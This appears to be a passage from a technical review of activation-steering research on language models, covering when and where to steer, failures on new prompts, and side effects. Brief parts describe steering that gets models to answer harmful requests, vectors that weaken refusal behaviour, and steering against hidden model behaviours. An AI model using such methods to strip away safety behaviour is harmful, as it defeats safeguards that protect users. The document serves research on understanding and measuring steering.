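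These experiments changed the text instead of the activations, so they show how much the written opening alone can affect the rest of the response. Capitals and numbering are easy cases, because the model can continue the pattern in what it has just written. Verse is similar, since a line break after a few words makes another short line likely. Criticism is probably different, because a polite opening can lead to either praise or criticism.

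Rhyme shows another way an early change can have a late effect. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters the first lines of 985 couplets. The larger models completed them with a rhyme about 60% of the time. The researchers used transcoders, which replace each MLP with a similar network whose features are easier to interpret, and found that some features at the end of the first line represented the sound to rhyme with.

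The researchers then steered at that position. They multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and added the rhyme features from another couplet, multiplied by 7. The larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. A change at the end of one line could determine the word at the end of the next.

However, steering did not clearly adapt the words in between to the new rhyme. The researchers tested this by removing the last word from the original and steered second lines and having the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each case. The model seems to store the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and make little use of it until the second line is nearly over, when it attends back to it. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku,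 in which changing a planned rhyme word also changed the words leading up to it.

An early position can therefore be a good place to steer even when the model is not yet using the information there. However, steering early does not necessarily shape the whole response. For example, a model could end its lines with the right sounds and still write prose in the rest of each line. The steered models were small by current standards, and the 8- and 14-billion-parameter ones showed slight signs of adapting the line, so planning may matter more in larger models.

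To test directly whether the opening determines the behaviour in any of the three running examples, one could steer only the first 32 tokens in one run and only the later tokens in another, tuning α separately for each. If it does, the first run should work almost as well as steering throughout, and the second should work much worse.

### Models that return to the question

A steered model can also return to the topic while the steering continues. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical matters while steering them towards unrelated concepts at every generated token. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a reasonable explanation.

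Such restarts were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of responses, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The other four models, all smaller, recovered in this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 responses. The count covers only explicit restarts, so it excludes responses in which a model drifted back to the question without comment.

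To find out what triggers a restart, the researchers copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of the steered responses into the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered runs. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. The off-topic text was therefore enough to prompt a correction, and steering made corrections rarer and less successful.

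A further experiment measured how well earlier text protects a response from steering. For 447 responses in which Llama had recovered, a judge scored the relevance of what the model wrote under the same push:

| Text before the scored part | Relevance |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| An on-topic opening written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own off-topic start and correction | 54.5 |

An unsteered opening more than tripled the relevance score. If the same holds for other behaviours, steering that begins partway through a response will have to overcome the text already there, which is a reason to start early. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to something beyond ordinary on-topic text, perhaps the wording of the correction or a change inside the model. Selection may explain part of the difference, because they chose the responses with corrections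 for having improved after the restart, while the other two rows come from newly generated text.

These recoveries may be less common when the model is steered toward verse or criticism. A poem about sorrow still answers the question "What is sorrow?", whereas a recipe in the middle of an explanation of probability is plainly a mistake. A model steered to refuse a harmless request might be more likely to recover, since the refusal conflicts with what the user asked for.

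### Long conversations

In a conversation, the cache can hold steered keys and values from many earlier replies. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations and kept the cache from turn to turn. Each reply had up to 300 tokens, so a conversation could contain up to 6,000 generated tokens. A judge counted the replies that were fluent and about the target concept.

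| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 36% | 10% |
| Linear-AcT, which transforms activations at several layers | 52% | 37% |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 93% | 80% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% | 71% |

Steering with the difference in means failed because the model fell into repetitive loops. Contrastive covariance steering, the researchers' own method, starts from the difference between the target concept's average activation and the average across all concepts. It then keeps only the part along directions where the target concept's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. This removes incidental features, such as the topic of the example texts. Steering with a vector that contains such features adds them at every token along with the concept, which may be why the vector without them lasted longer.

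The difference in means may have been close to collapse from the start, which complicates this explanation. It already failed almost two thirds of the time on the first turn, where the researchers tuned every method. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the cache from the effect of the text, since a model can keep repeating itself just from reading its own repetitive reply. To measure how much of the decline comes from the cache, one could recompute the keys and values without steering for the same conversation up to some turn, then steer only the next reply.

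Steering and prompting failed in different ways. With the cleaner vector, the share of replies about the concept rose from 95% to 98%, but the share that were also fluent fell to 80%. With the system prompt, the writing stayed fluent but the model drifted away from the concept. This matches the simple attention example, in which steered tokens take up a growing share of the text while the prompt's share shrinks. A researcher could lower α as the conversation goes on, and Xenos and colleagues suggest a similar schedule for conversations of more than 20 turns.

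Ordinary steering can fade too, though the evidence is limited. *Memory Inception* (2026), which steers by placing guidance directly in the cache, tested dialogues in which the desired behaviour changed partway through. On Qwen3-30B, difference-in-means steering scored 0.526 for following the new guidance across all the dialogues and 0.497 in the 24-turn ones. Prompting scored 0.438 and 0.344, and the paper's cache method scored 0.816 and 0.651. The cache method therefore had the highest score at 24 turns, but also the largest drop. On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary steering scored slightly higher than the cache method at 24 turns, 1.380 against 1.344.

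Most individual responses in this research are short. The studies of sparse timing used up to 128 tokens for their main tests and 256 for everyday instructions, and GCM recorded responses of up to 128. The conversations were much longer in total, but each reply in Xenos and colleagues' test was at most 300 tokens. Steering can keep working for far longer, as it did in the looping experiments, where maths solutions ran to 32,768 tokens, but the aim there was to make the model finish. In a 2,000-word critical essay, a steered style would have to hold for roughly twenty times as many tokens as the main timing tests covered.

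## Do the chosen points work on new kinds of prompt?

The chosen points sometimes work on new kinds of prompt, but much less often than the results on the original prompts suggest. For each behaviour, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues chose the heads, built the vectors and tuned the steering strength on the same 50 pairs of prompts. On prompts from other datasets, the success rate fell to between 10% and 80%, depending on the model and the behaviour.

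### Results on other datasets

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues drew 100 new prompts from each dataset and repeated this with three random seeds, for 300 responses. In describing the datasets, they cite AlpacaEval (a collection of everyday instructions), a collection of story-writing prompts, and a set of tests written by language models. The new prompts for refusal, verse and sycophancy presumably came from these three sources respectively.

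The table compares the results with the best ones on the original prompts, using the difference in means and fewer than 10% of heads. Each range covers the three models.

| Behaviour | Original prompts | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 64–96% | 40–80% |
| Criticism | 100% | 10–30% |
| Verse | 94–96% | 20–80% |

Some drop was inevitable, because each figure in the middle column is the best of many settings on only 50 prompts. But picking the best setting this way can't explain a fall from 100% to 30% or less. With 300 responses, chance alone would usually move a success rate by no more than about six points.

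Criticism was the easiest behaviour to steer on the original prompts but the hardest on new ones, where the judge found more criticism in 10% to 30% of responses. Steering may have had almost no effect on the new prompts, because the judge found more criticism in 22% to 34% of responses on the original haiku even when steering was very weak.

The judge's question may also suit the new prompts poorly. It is about flaws and suggested improvements, which makes sense for a haiku. But in tests of sycophancy, a user often states an opinion, on politics for example, and then asks for the model's. A model that politely disagreed would be less sycophantic without suggesting any improvements. People could check this by reading a sample of the responses that the judge failed.

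Steering every head at α = 1 was also viable on the new datasets, again depending on the model and the behaviour, though it sometimes made responses less fluent or relevant. Choosing heads therefore gave no consistent advantage on new prompts. Steering every head also helps to diagnose failures, because if it works on the original prompts but fails on new ones, the choice of heads can't be the cause.

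### Heads, vector or strength?

Steering can fail on new prompts in three ways:

- **The heads are wrong.** The model may use different heads to handle the new prompts. Heads that pick up a user's opinion of a poem may play no part when the opinion is about taxes.
- **The vector is wrong.** The heads may still matter, but the change that produces the behaviour now points in another direction.
- **The strength is wrong.** The heads and vector may both be right, but the push is too weak or too strong.

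Steering can fail on new prompts simply because the strength is too low. Suppose we add the invented verse vector from earlier, v = (3, 1), and a response comes out in verse once the first coordinate reaches 8. On the original prompts that coordinate starts at 2, so α = 2 is enough. If it starts at −1 on the new prompts, α = 2 only raises it to 5, and reaching 8 takes α = 3.

The held-out test carried over the heads, vector and strength together, so a low score can't show which of them failed. To find out, a researcher could write contrastive pairs from the new kind of prompt and re-estimate one thing at a time:

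| Re-estimated on the new prompts | Heads | Vector | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original | Original | Original |
| Strength only | Original | Original | New |
| Vector | Original | New | New |
| Heads | New | Original | New |
| Everything | New | New | New |

The strength must be retuned in the last three rows, because a strength that suits one set of heads or one vector may not suit another. The second row is therefore the right comparison for the third and fourth. The fourth row is possible because the original pairs give a difference in means for every head, including those GCM did not choose. The number of heads should be the same in every row.

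If success rises sharply between the first row and the second, the steering strength was the main problem. If it rises sharply only with a new vector, the original heads were good enough. If replacing the vector or the heads alone doesn't help but replacing both does, the original vector and heads had both failed. If success is still low in the last row, the behaviour may be hard to steer on these prompts, or the judge may be scoring the wrong thing.

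This would take little computation. Tuning four rows over ten strengths on 50 prompts takes 2,000 responses, and testing all five rows on 100 further prompts takes 500. The original experiments used 90,000 responses for each combination of model and behaviour.

Comparing the two lists of heads directly would take even less work, but it could mislead. Yan and colleagues found that quite different sets of heads can score about equally well, so a small overlap between the lists wouldn't show that the original heads had stopped working.

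### What pairs with one changed word can teach

The wording of the pairs is a plausible cause of the drop. GCM may have found heads that only detect "love" and "hate" or "prose" and "verse", since all the haiku pairs and all the verse pairs rely on those words. Refusal, where the changed word differs from pair to pair, had the highest minimum success rate on new prompts. This fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence because there are only three behaviours, each with its own datasets and question for the judge.

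*A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) considers pairs of prompts that are identical except that one uses "love" and the other "hate". The paper treats the rest of the prompt as a possible confounder, meaning something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, even though such a pair resembles a randomised controlled trial.

The identical text around a changed word cancels out only if the word has the same effect whatever the surrounding text. Averaging over more pairs can't remove an effect that every pair shares. Suppose the first coordinate of a head's output represents disapproval and the second represents finding fault with imagery. If changing "love" to "hate" adds (3, 2) for every haiku, the vector is (3, 2) however many haiku the researcher uses. Adding 2 to the second coordinate is at best useless when the prompt is a question about taxes.

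The verse vector has a related problem. Steering with it adds the instruction to write verse and subtracts the instruction to write prose. A typical request for a story contains no instruction to write prose, so steering subtracts something that isn't there, which may push the activation somewhere unhelpful.

More varied pairs would help with both problems. A researcher could ask for verse with "Write this as a poem" or "Answer in rhyming couplets", leave the style instruction out of some prose prompts, and move it to the end of others. A head that responds only to the word "verse" would then score lower.

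Testing the existing heads on prompts that contain both words of a contrasting pair, such as "verse" and "prose", would also be useful. "Explain in verse what prose is" and "Explain in prose what verse is" use the same words but should lead to different kinds of response. A head that carries the instruction should behave differently on the two prompts, whereas one that only detects "verse" should respond to that word in both, with some difference due to word order. For the haiku, the prompt could be "My sister hates this haiku, but I love it".

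### Prompts of another length

Version 1 of the GCM paper uses a separate vector for each token position. These vectors are easy to apply when the prompts within a pair line up, but it is unclear which vector belongs at which token in a prompt of a different length.

Whether to count positions from the start or the end of the prompt depends on the template. The verse instruction is in the system prompt, before the question, so the changed word is always the same distance from the start. In the haiku prompts, "I hate this haiku. Critique it for me" comes after the haiku, so the changed word is always the same distance from the end. In the refusal pairs, the changed word can be anywhere in the prompt.

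Counting tokens from the wrong end distorts the vector. Before the changed word, the difference between the two runs is zero. Suppose that, counting from the start, "hate" has appeared by token 30 in 20 of the 50 haiku pairs, and that the difference is 1 in each of those 20. The average at token 30 is then 0.4, so the size of the vector there depends as much on the lengths of the haiku as on criticism.

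In a new prompt, token 30 could be part of a name or the middle of a question. If positions are counted from the start and the prompt is longer than any of the originals, its last tokens have no steering vector. The model begins its response from those tokens, so this could weaken steering a lot.

To separate the effect of prompt length from that of content, the researcher could add a neutral sentence to the original prompts, such as "Thank you for your help today", and steer with the same heads, vectors and strength. If steering then works much less often, the cause is probably misaligned token positions. The researcher could fix this by using one vector for all positions, or by adding the vector only at the last few tokens, counting from the end.

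### Differences from one prompt to the next

Even within one dataset, the same vector can help on some prompts and not on others. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition, Panickssery and colleagues' method, and found that its effect varied widely between inputs, partly because of incidental features of the prompts. For some behaviours the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. Many others could not be steered at any layer or strength they tried, so a better choice of layer would not have helped.

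They also found that vectors that worked on the original kind of prompt tended to work on new kinds. GCM's results for criticism are a clear exception, with complete success on the haiku and very little elsewhere. This may be because all 50 pairs used the same template.

An average can hide this variation. If steering raises a behaviour's score by 4 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average gain is 1, and the vector looks weak but harmless. GCM's success rates avoid this because the judge passes or fails each response. But a 50% success rate could mean either that half the prompts can't be steered, or that all of them can but half need a different strength. Researchers could distinguish these cases by counting the prompts that succeed at one or more strengths, as long as they also count how often unsteered or randomly steered responses pass.

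Two recent methods adjust the steering to each input. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) separates when to steer from how to steer. It adjusts the strength of an existing steering method for each layer and input, because steering every input equally harms performance when no steering is needed. This could help if steering fails on new prompts because its strength is wrong, but it does not correct a bad steering vector.

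The steering direction can also vary with the activation. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares each activation with two sets of reference examples, one with the target attribute and one without, and changes it according to where it lies relative to both. The difference in means, by contrast, adds the same vector everywhere. On tasks that included getting language models to answer harmful requests and controlling the style of images, the method did as well as existing ones or better. Where it only equalled them, a single vector was presumably adequate. The method also still depends on its reference examples. If they are all haiku, an activation from a question about politics may be far from all of them.

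### Did the vector learn the answer or its letter?

A vector can fail on new prompts because it never represented the intended behaviour. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tests this with multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to change how an answer is expressed without changing what it means.

The main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. The researchers built steering vectors from prompts where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the vector, layer, position and strength the same and changed only the meanings of the letters.

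Reassigning the answer letters can test whether a vector built to push from "taboo" towards "expected" represents the meaning or the letter. If "expected" moves from C to A, with B now meaning "taboo" and C "normal", a vector that represents the meaning should favour A, while one that represents the letter should still favour C.

The table shows how much steering changes, on average, the log-probability of the target answer relative to the answer it steers away from, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. It covers four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

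| Meanings of A / B / C | Push towards the old letter | Push towards the right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, steering looks very effective. A change of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the target answer over the other by about a hundred. When every letter changes its meaning, as in the second and third rows, steering pushes slightly away from the right meaning. The largest remaining push towards the right meaning, 2.18, comes from a row where A still means taboo, so the letters may account for some of that as well.

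The vectors' effect depended on the particular letters. In Mistral, the push towards the old position in the alphabet was 4.68 with A, B and C. It fell to 0.97 when the options were X, Y and Z, and to 0.32 when they were 1, 2 and 3.

The researchers also tried steering heads chosen by probe accuracy, as in *Inference-Time Intervention*. In the three models where this improved results on validation data, steering again followed the letter more than the meaning.

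The layer did make a difference. With vectors of equal length, steering halfway through the network slightly favoured the meaning, while steering three quarters of the way through clearly favoured the letter. A vector at a later layer may act more directly on the scores of particular tokens because it is closer to the output. Choosing the layer with the largest effect on the original questions would have meant choosing the three-quarters point, where the effect carried over badly.

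Reading the vector at a point in the prompt before the list of options removed 98% of the push towards the old letter. But removing the letters' influence doesn't guarantee control over the meaning. When the researchers removed the small part of the vector that carried nearly all of that influence, the push towards the right meaning did not increase.

The results also varied between models and tasks. In a larger test that also changed the order of the options, Qwen's vector followed the meaning more than the letter, with an average effect of 2.20 for meaning and 1.55 for the letter. On Social Chemistry 101, a set of actions to be judged bad, acceptable or good, the vectors followed the meaning more on average across models under all five new assignments of letters. The choice of layer may partly explain this, because three of the four models were steered nearer the middle of the network on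 that task.

The vectors' effects in free text differed from their effects on multiple-choice questions. The researchers applied the vectors published by Panickssery and colleagues to two Llama 2 models and had three judge models score the responses from 0 to 10. The refusal vector had greatly raised the probability of the refusing option in multiple-choice questions, but it lowered the free-text score by only 0.13. The sycophancy vector did not raise the multiple-choice score, but it raised the free-text score by 1.11.

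GCM builds its pairs from free text, so it avoids this mismatch. The word "verse" could still play the same role in its prompts as the letter C does here, so varying the wording is as important as varying the questions.

### Other models

The heads chosen in one model can't be reused in another, since head 5 in layer 20 of Qwen has no counterpart in OLMo. The procedure for finding them has to carry over instead. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on far more models than the methods' developers had used, up to 36 from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters.

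One of the three, function vectors, chooses heads much as GCM does. It starts from prompts that show a task through examples, such as words with their antonyms, and scrambles the answers so the examples are useless. It then patches each head with its average output on prompts with correct examples, and measures how far this restores the right answer. The method sums the best heads' average outputs to make the steering vector, then adds it to the residual stream at a single layer. In GPT-J, one of the models in the original research, about ten heads were enough.

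Da Silva and colleagues applied this to 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They searched every layer, tried between 2 and 1,024 heads, and varied the strength from 0.5 to 64. Even so, performance varied greatly, and several model families showed no improvement or got worse. Their examples of unreliable behaviour include Llama 3.1 70B, so the problem also affects large models.

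These failures differ from GCM's drop on new datasets. The heads, vector and strength were fitted separately to each model, so none had to transfer. Ranking heads by their causal effect, summing their outputs and inserting the sum at one layer sometimes didn't work. The tasks needed replies of only a word or so, and GCM steers its heads separately, so the failure rate for verse or criticism could be quite different.

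Another of the methods, DoLa, assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually across layers. It compares the final layer's token probabilities with those at an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen. With its best settings, it raised Llama 7B's accuracy on one measure of truthfulness from 26% to 32%. It made no difference to Mistral 7B's accuracy and lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 44% to 39%. In the models that Da Silva and colleagues examined, correct and incorrect answers tended to become probable at the same layer, so comparing layers revealed little about which answer was true.

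The GCM experiments cover only three models, so we can't tell how unusual SOLAR's resistance to refusal steering is. We would learn more by repeating the experiment on a dozen more models, even with only one behaviour and one kind of vector, than by searching more finely over heads and strengths in the same three.

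## What else changes when a behaviour is steered?

Steering towards one behaviour usually changes many others. A model steered to criticise a haiku may also write longer answers or give more examples, and a judge that checks only for criticism will not detect these changes. In 2024, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* warned that steering often makes models perform worse, and that many papers did not measure the loss or understated it. Researchers often steer only a few places in the hope of limiting the damage, but the evidence that this works is mixed. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), for example, steers about a quarter of the heads in each chosen layer, partly to avoid disrupting the others.

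### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of side effects. It lists 67 behaviours, such as showing empathy, giving examples, explaining code and declining borderline requests. Most are diffuse, because a judge has to read the response to assess them.

For each behaviour, the researchers computed a difference-in-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts. They added it to the residual stream at every token, at one layer near the middle of the network. They used Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 52 of the 67 behaviours in each Gemma model and 47 in the Qwen model. The researchers kept the behaviours that steering did not reliably change on the list as possible side effects.

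A side effect can appear only if the prompt allows it. A poem, for instance, can't show whether a model has become careless about security in code. The researchers therefore used 96 prompts of six kinds: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline harmful requests. For each prompt they tried five steering strengths, all within a range where the text stayed coherent, and generated four responses at each. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every response on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. This took about 128,000 responses per model.

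The result is a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. For a single prompt, the effect is the slope of the line that best fits the scores:

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s ÷ Σ(α − ᾱ)²

Here s is the score of a response at strength α, and ᾱ is the average strength. Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average empathy scores are 2.0, 2.2, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.5. The top of the fraction is −4 − 2.2 + 0 + 2.2 + 5 = 1, and the bottom is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, so the slope is 0.1. The table entry is the average slope over the 96 prompts. Multiplying a slope by the width of the range of strengths gives the total change, which in this example is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points.

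This total is the change from the strongest push away from the steered behaviour to the strongest push towards it, so the change relative to no steering is only about half as large. If pushing in either direction lowered a score by half a point, the slope would be zero, so the table is good for detecting trade-offs between behaviours but poor for detecting general damage.

### From terse to elaborate

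Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a statistically significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Most of these effects were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. Only 7% of them exceeded half a point in the smaller Gemma model, and only 22% to 23% did in the other two models. In a small control test, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The side effects therefore depend on the direction of the vector, not just on the fact that the model was disturbed.

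Some of the largest effects in the smaller Gemma model were:

| Steered towards | Measured behaviour | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the policy behind a refusal | Volunteering suggestions | +1.09 |
| Working towards a solution for a customer | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Adding security checks to code | Volunteering suggestions | +0.92 |
| Answering only what the user asked | Giving examples | −0.92 |
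| Explaining the policy behind a refusal | Writing punchy copy | −0.89 |

All of these involve saying more or saying less. In each model, a single pattern that runs from terse to elaborate accounts for about 64% of the variance in the table. Two lists of numbers can therefore reproduce much of the table. One gives how strongly steering each behaviour pushes the model towards elaboration, and the other gives how strongly each measured behaviour responds to that push. If steering towards security checks has a push of 2 and giving examples has a response of 0.3, the predicted effect of the first on the second is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points.

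The pattern still accounted for 71% to 76% of the variance after the researchers adjusted the judge's scores for response length, so length alone does not explain it. Overlap between the judge's questions is not a sufficient explanation either, because the leading pattern in the scores of unsteered responses explains at most 10% of their variance.

However, a few large effects can account for most of the variance. Nearly half of the significant effects consist mostly of something other than this pattern, so checking only for changes in elaboration would miss a lot.

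The pattern casts further doubt on GCM's results for criticism. The judge looks for extra suggestions or flaws, so a vector that only made the model more forthcoming could satisfy it, and the response would still be fluent and relevant. Researchers could check this by applying the criticism vector to requests with nothing to criticise, such as a question about how tides work. If the model offers more suggestions there too, some of its apparent criticism is probably elaboration.

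The broad pattern is more reliable than most individual entries. When Ong and colleagues split the prompts in half, at least 99% of the 100 largest effects had the same sign in both halves. A second judge from another model family ranked a sample of responses very similarly to the first (a correlation of 0.93). The human check was weaker. One of the researchers corrected ratings that a language model had drafted for 15 behaviours, and the judge's scores met the agreement threshold for only four.

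### Why similar vectors can have opposite effects

In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This could be because a thorough answer has room for caveats, while an answer focused on uncertainty may cover less. Among the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs in the two directions.

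Similarity between two steering vectors is symmetric, so any forecast based on it alone must be the same for how steering behaviour A changes behaviour B as for how steering B changes A. When the two effects have opposite signs, at least one forecast is wrong.

But this asymmetry can't fully explain how badly similarity performs in practice. If 26% of pairs have opposite signs, an otherwise perfect similarity measure would still predict the sign of 87% of effects correctly, because it would get only one of the two effects wrong in each of those pairs. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in effects for behaviours left out when fitting the forecast, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. In a smaller experiment that steered each behaviour at its own layer, cosine similarity explained none of the variance.

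A more basic problem is that cosine similarity only compares two steering vectors. To predict whether steering one behaviour will change another, we need to know how later layers transform the first behaviour's vector and what the network's activations look like when the second behaviour occurs.

Steering a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its safety behaviour. To check whether a new vector is safe to use, some researchers measure its similarity to the refusal vector. In all three models, Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and the measured effect on refusal, so it is better to test safety behaviour directly.

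### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues' forecasting method represents the steered behaviour by its steering vector and the measured behaviour by a probe. It uses only ordinary, unsteered responses, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model:

1. Record the residual stream at the steering layer and at another layer four or five layers later, and have the judge score each response on all 67 behaviours.
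2. For each behaviour, train a linear probe r to predict the judge's score from the later layer.
3. Train a linear map W to predict the residual stream at the later layer from the one at the steering layer.
4. Estimate the effect of a steering vector v as (Wv) · r.

The map W estimates what the push becomes by the later layer, and the probe estimates how much that would change the measured behaviour. The forecasts for two behaviours can have opposite signs. In an invented two-dimensional example, suppose W keeps the first coordinate and doubles the second, and the probes are (1, −1) for thoroughness and (0.5, 1) for disclosing uncertainty.

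| Steered towards | v | Wv | Forecast for thoroughness | Forecast for disclosing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.6) | −1.0 | 1.9 |

The thoroughness and disclosure vectors each increase their own behaviour. Steering towards thoroughness also increases disclosure, but steering towards disclosure reduces thoroughness. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.6, and because this measure is symmetric, it would predict the same sign for both side effects.

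To test the method, the researchers left out one steered behaviour at a time and forecast its effects on the others. The table gives the average rank correlation between the forecast and measured effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It covers the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could read reliably.

| Basis of forecast | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
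|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Probes, without the map W | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probes and map | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Known effects of the most similar vector | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Estimated ceiling from measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The full method beats cosine similarity in all three models but falls far short of the ceiling. Copying the known effects of the most similar vector works better still, but it needs that model's table of effects, which takes a lot of work to build. Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. Replacing Wv with the change that steering actually caused helped noticeably only in the larger Gemma model.

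The method is better at predicting whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. In the 10% of cases where it predicted the largest effects, it got the direction right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

Cosine similarity got the direction right in 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top tenth, and the differences between these figures and the new method's are too small to distinguish from chance. The new method's clearer advantages are that it ranks effects better across the whole list and covers more behaviours. It needs only a probe for the measured behaviour, so it can forecast effects on the 15 to 20 behaviours per model that have no working steering vector.

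The forecast is also poor at finding the largest side effects. The top tenth of its predictions included only 18% to 23% of the largest tenth of actual effects, although it got the direction right for at least 90% of the ones it included. The size of an effect depends mainly on which behaviour is measured, and much less on which is steered. Knowing which behaviours are sensitive to steering in general therefore predicted size better than the forecast did.

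A researcher with a new verse vector could use the forecast to choose which behaviours to test, and add any that earlier steering had often changed. Checking 20 behaviours on the 96 prompts at one strength would take 96 steered responses, 96 unsteered ones and 3,840 judge scores, which is much less work than building the full table.

### Do fewer intervention points mean fewer side effects?

Ong and colleagues changed the whole residual stream at one layer in each model, so their main results can't show whether steering fewer components would help. The GCM experiments compare different numbers of heads, and at first sight they contradict the idea that steering fewer helps. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested their steered models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The head-selection methods that steered best tended to lower the scores most. Steering every head at α =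 1 also worked well in many cases but lowered the scores only slightly.

The difference in strength may account for this. With the difference in means, the best settings for selected heads used strengths from 6 to 10. Suppose a model has 1,600 heads, each with a steering vector of length 1, and the vectors point in unrelated directions. Squared lengths then add:

- Steering all 1,600 heads at α = 1 gives a total change of length √1,600 = 40.
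- Steering 80 heads at α = 8 gives a total change of length √(80 × 8²) ≈ 72.

The second change affects a twentieth as many heads but is nearly twice as large. If all the vectors pointed the same way, the totals would be 1,600 and 640, and the first change would be larger, so we can't tell from the number of heads which intervention is larger. In either case, each selected head moves eight times as far as it normally would between the two kinds of prompt. All-heads steering at α = 1 keeps each head close to values it produces in ordinary use.

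Steering well-chosen heads lowered MMLU scores more than steering random ones, even though the researchers tried the same range of strengths (α) on both. One possible reason is that the same α pushes some heads further than others. At α = 8, a head with the vector (3, 1) moves by (24, 8), whereas one with (0.3, 0.1) moves by (2.4, 0.8). GCM probably favours heads whose outputs differ greatly between prompts, and these would get larger pushes. It may also pick heads that are important for many other tasks, in which case steering them would do more harm even with a push of equal length.

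Lower MMLU scores may also reflect successful steering, since a model that refuses a question or answers it in verse may lose marks without having lost any knowledge. All-heads steering produced the behaviour with little drop in MMLU scores, which seems to count against this explanation, but the researchers measured its success on their own prompts. Their vectors are specific to token positions, and MMLU questions have different lengths and layouts, so weak steering may not have produced the behaviour there. Checking how often the steered model refuses or uses verse on MMLU would show whether the explanation holds.

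MMLU can also miss harm to written answers, as it did in Izawa and colleagues' experiments. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues report the same problem with multiple-choice tests when they tried to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 models by steering. This is consistent with the GCM experiments, where all-heads steering hardly affected MMLU scores but sometimes made responses less fluent or relevant. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe these effects as inconsistent and call all-heads steering brittle.

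Other experiments give more support to selecting heads. When Zeng and colleagues steered models to follow system instructions over conflicting user ones, using all heads instead of selected ones slightly improved compliance in some settings but made the text collapse 14 times as often. In Tallini and colleagues' tests, spreading the change over all heads also lowered MMLU accuracy more. But steering only the selected heads still lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 66.1 to 57.6 at Zeng and colleagues' default strength. All-heads steering might also have done better at a lower strength, since it disrupted the text much more for only a slight gain in compliance.

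The kind of change can matter as much as the number of places changed. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studies steering that adds a vector v to the queries of attention heads, which changes the score of a token with key k by v · k. With v = (3, 1) and k = (1, 0), the score rises by 3, and the head may attend less to another token that the model needs. The paper attributes much of the ability lost under steering to this shift in attention. It restricts the vector to directions that leave scores for the relevant keys unchanged, such as (0, 1) in this example. GCM avoids this shift within the heads it steers, but it can still alter the queries and keys of later layers.

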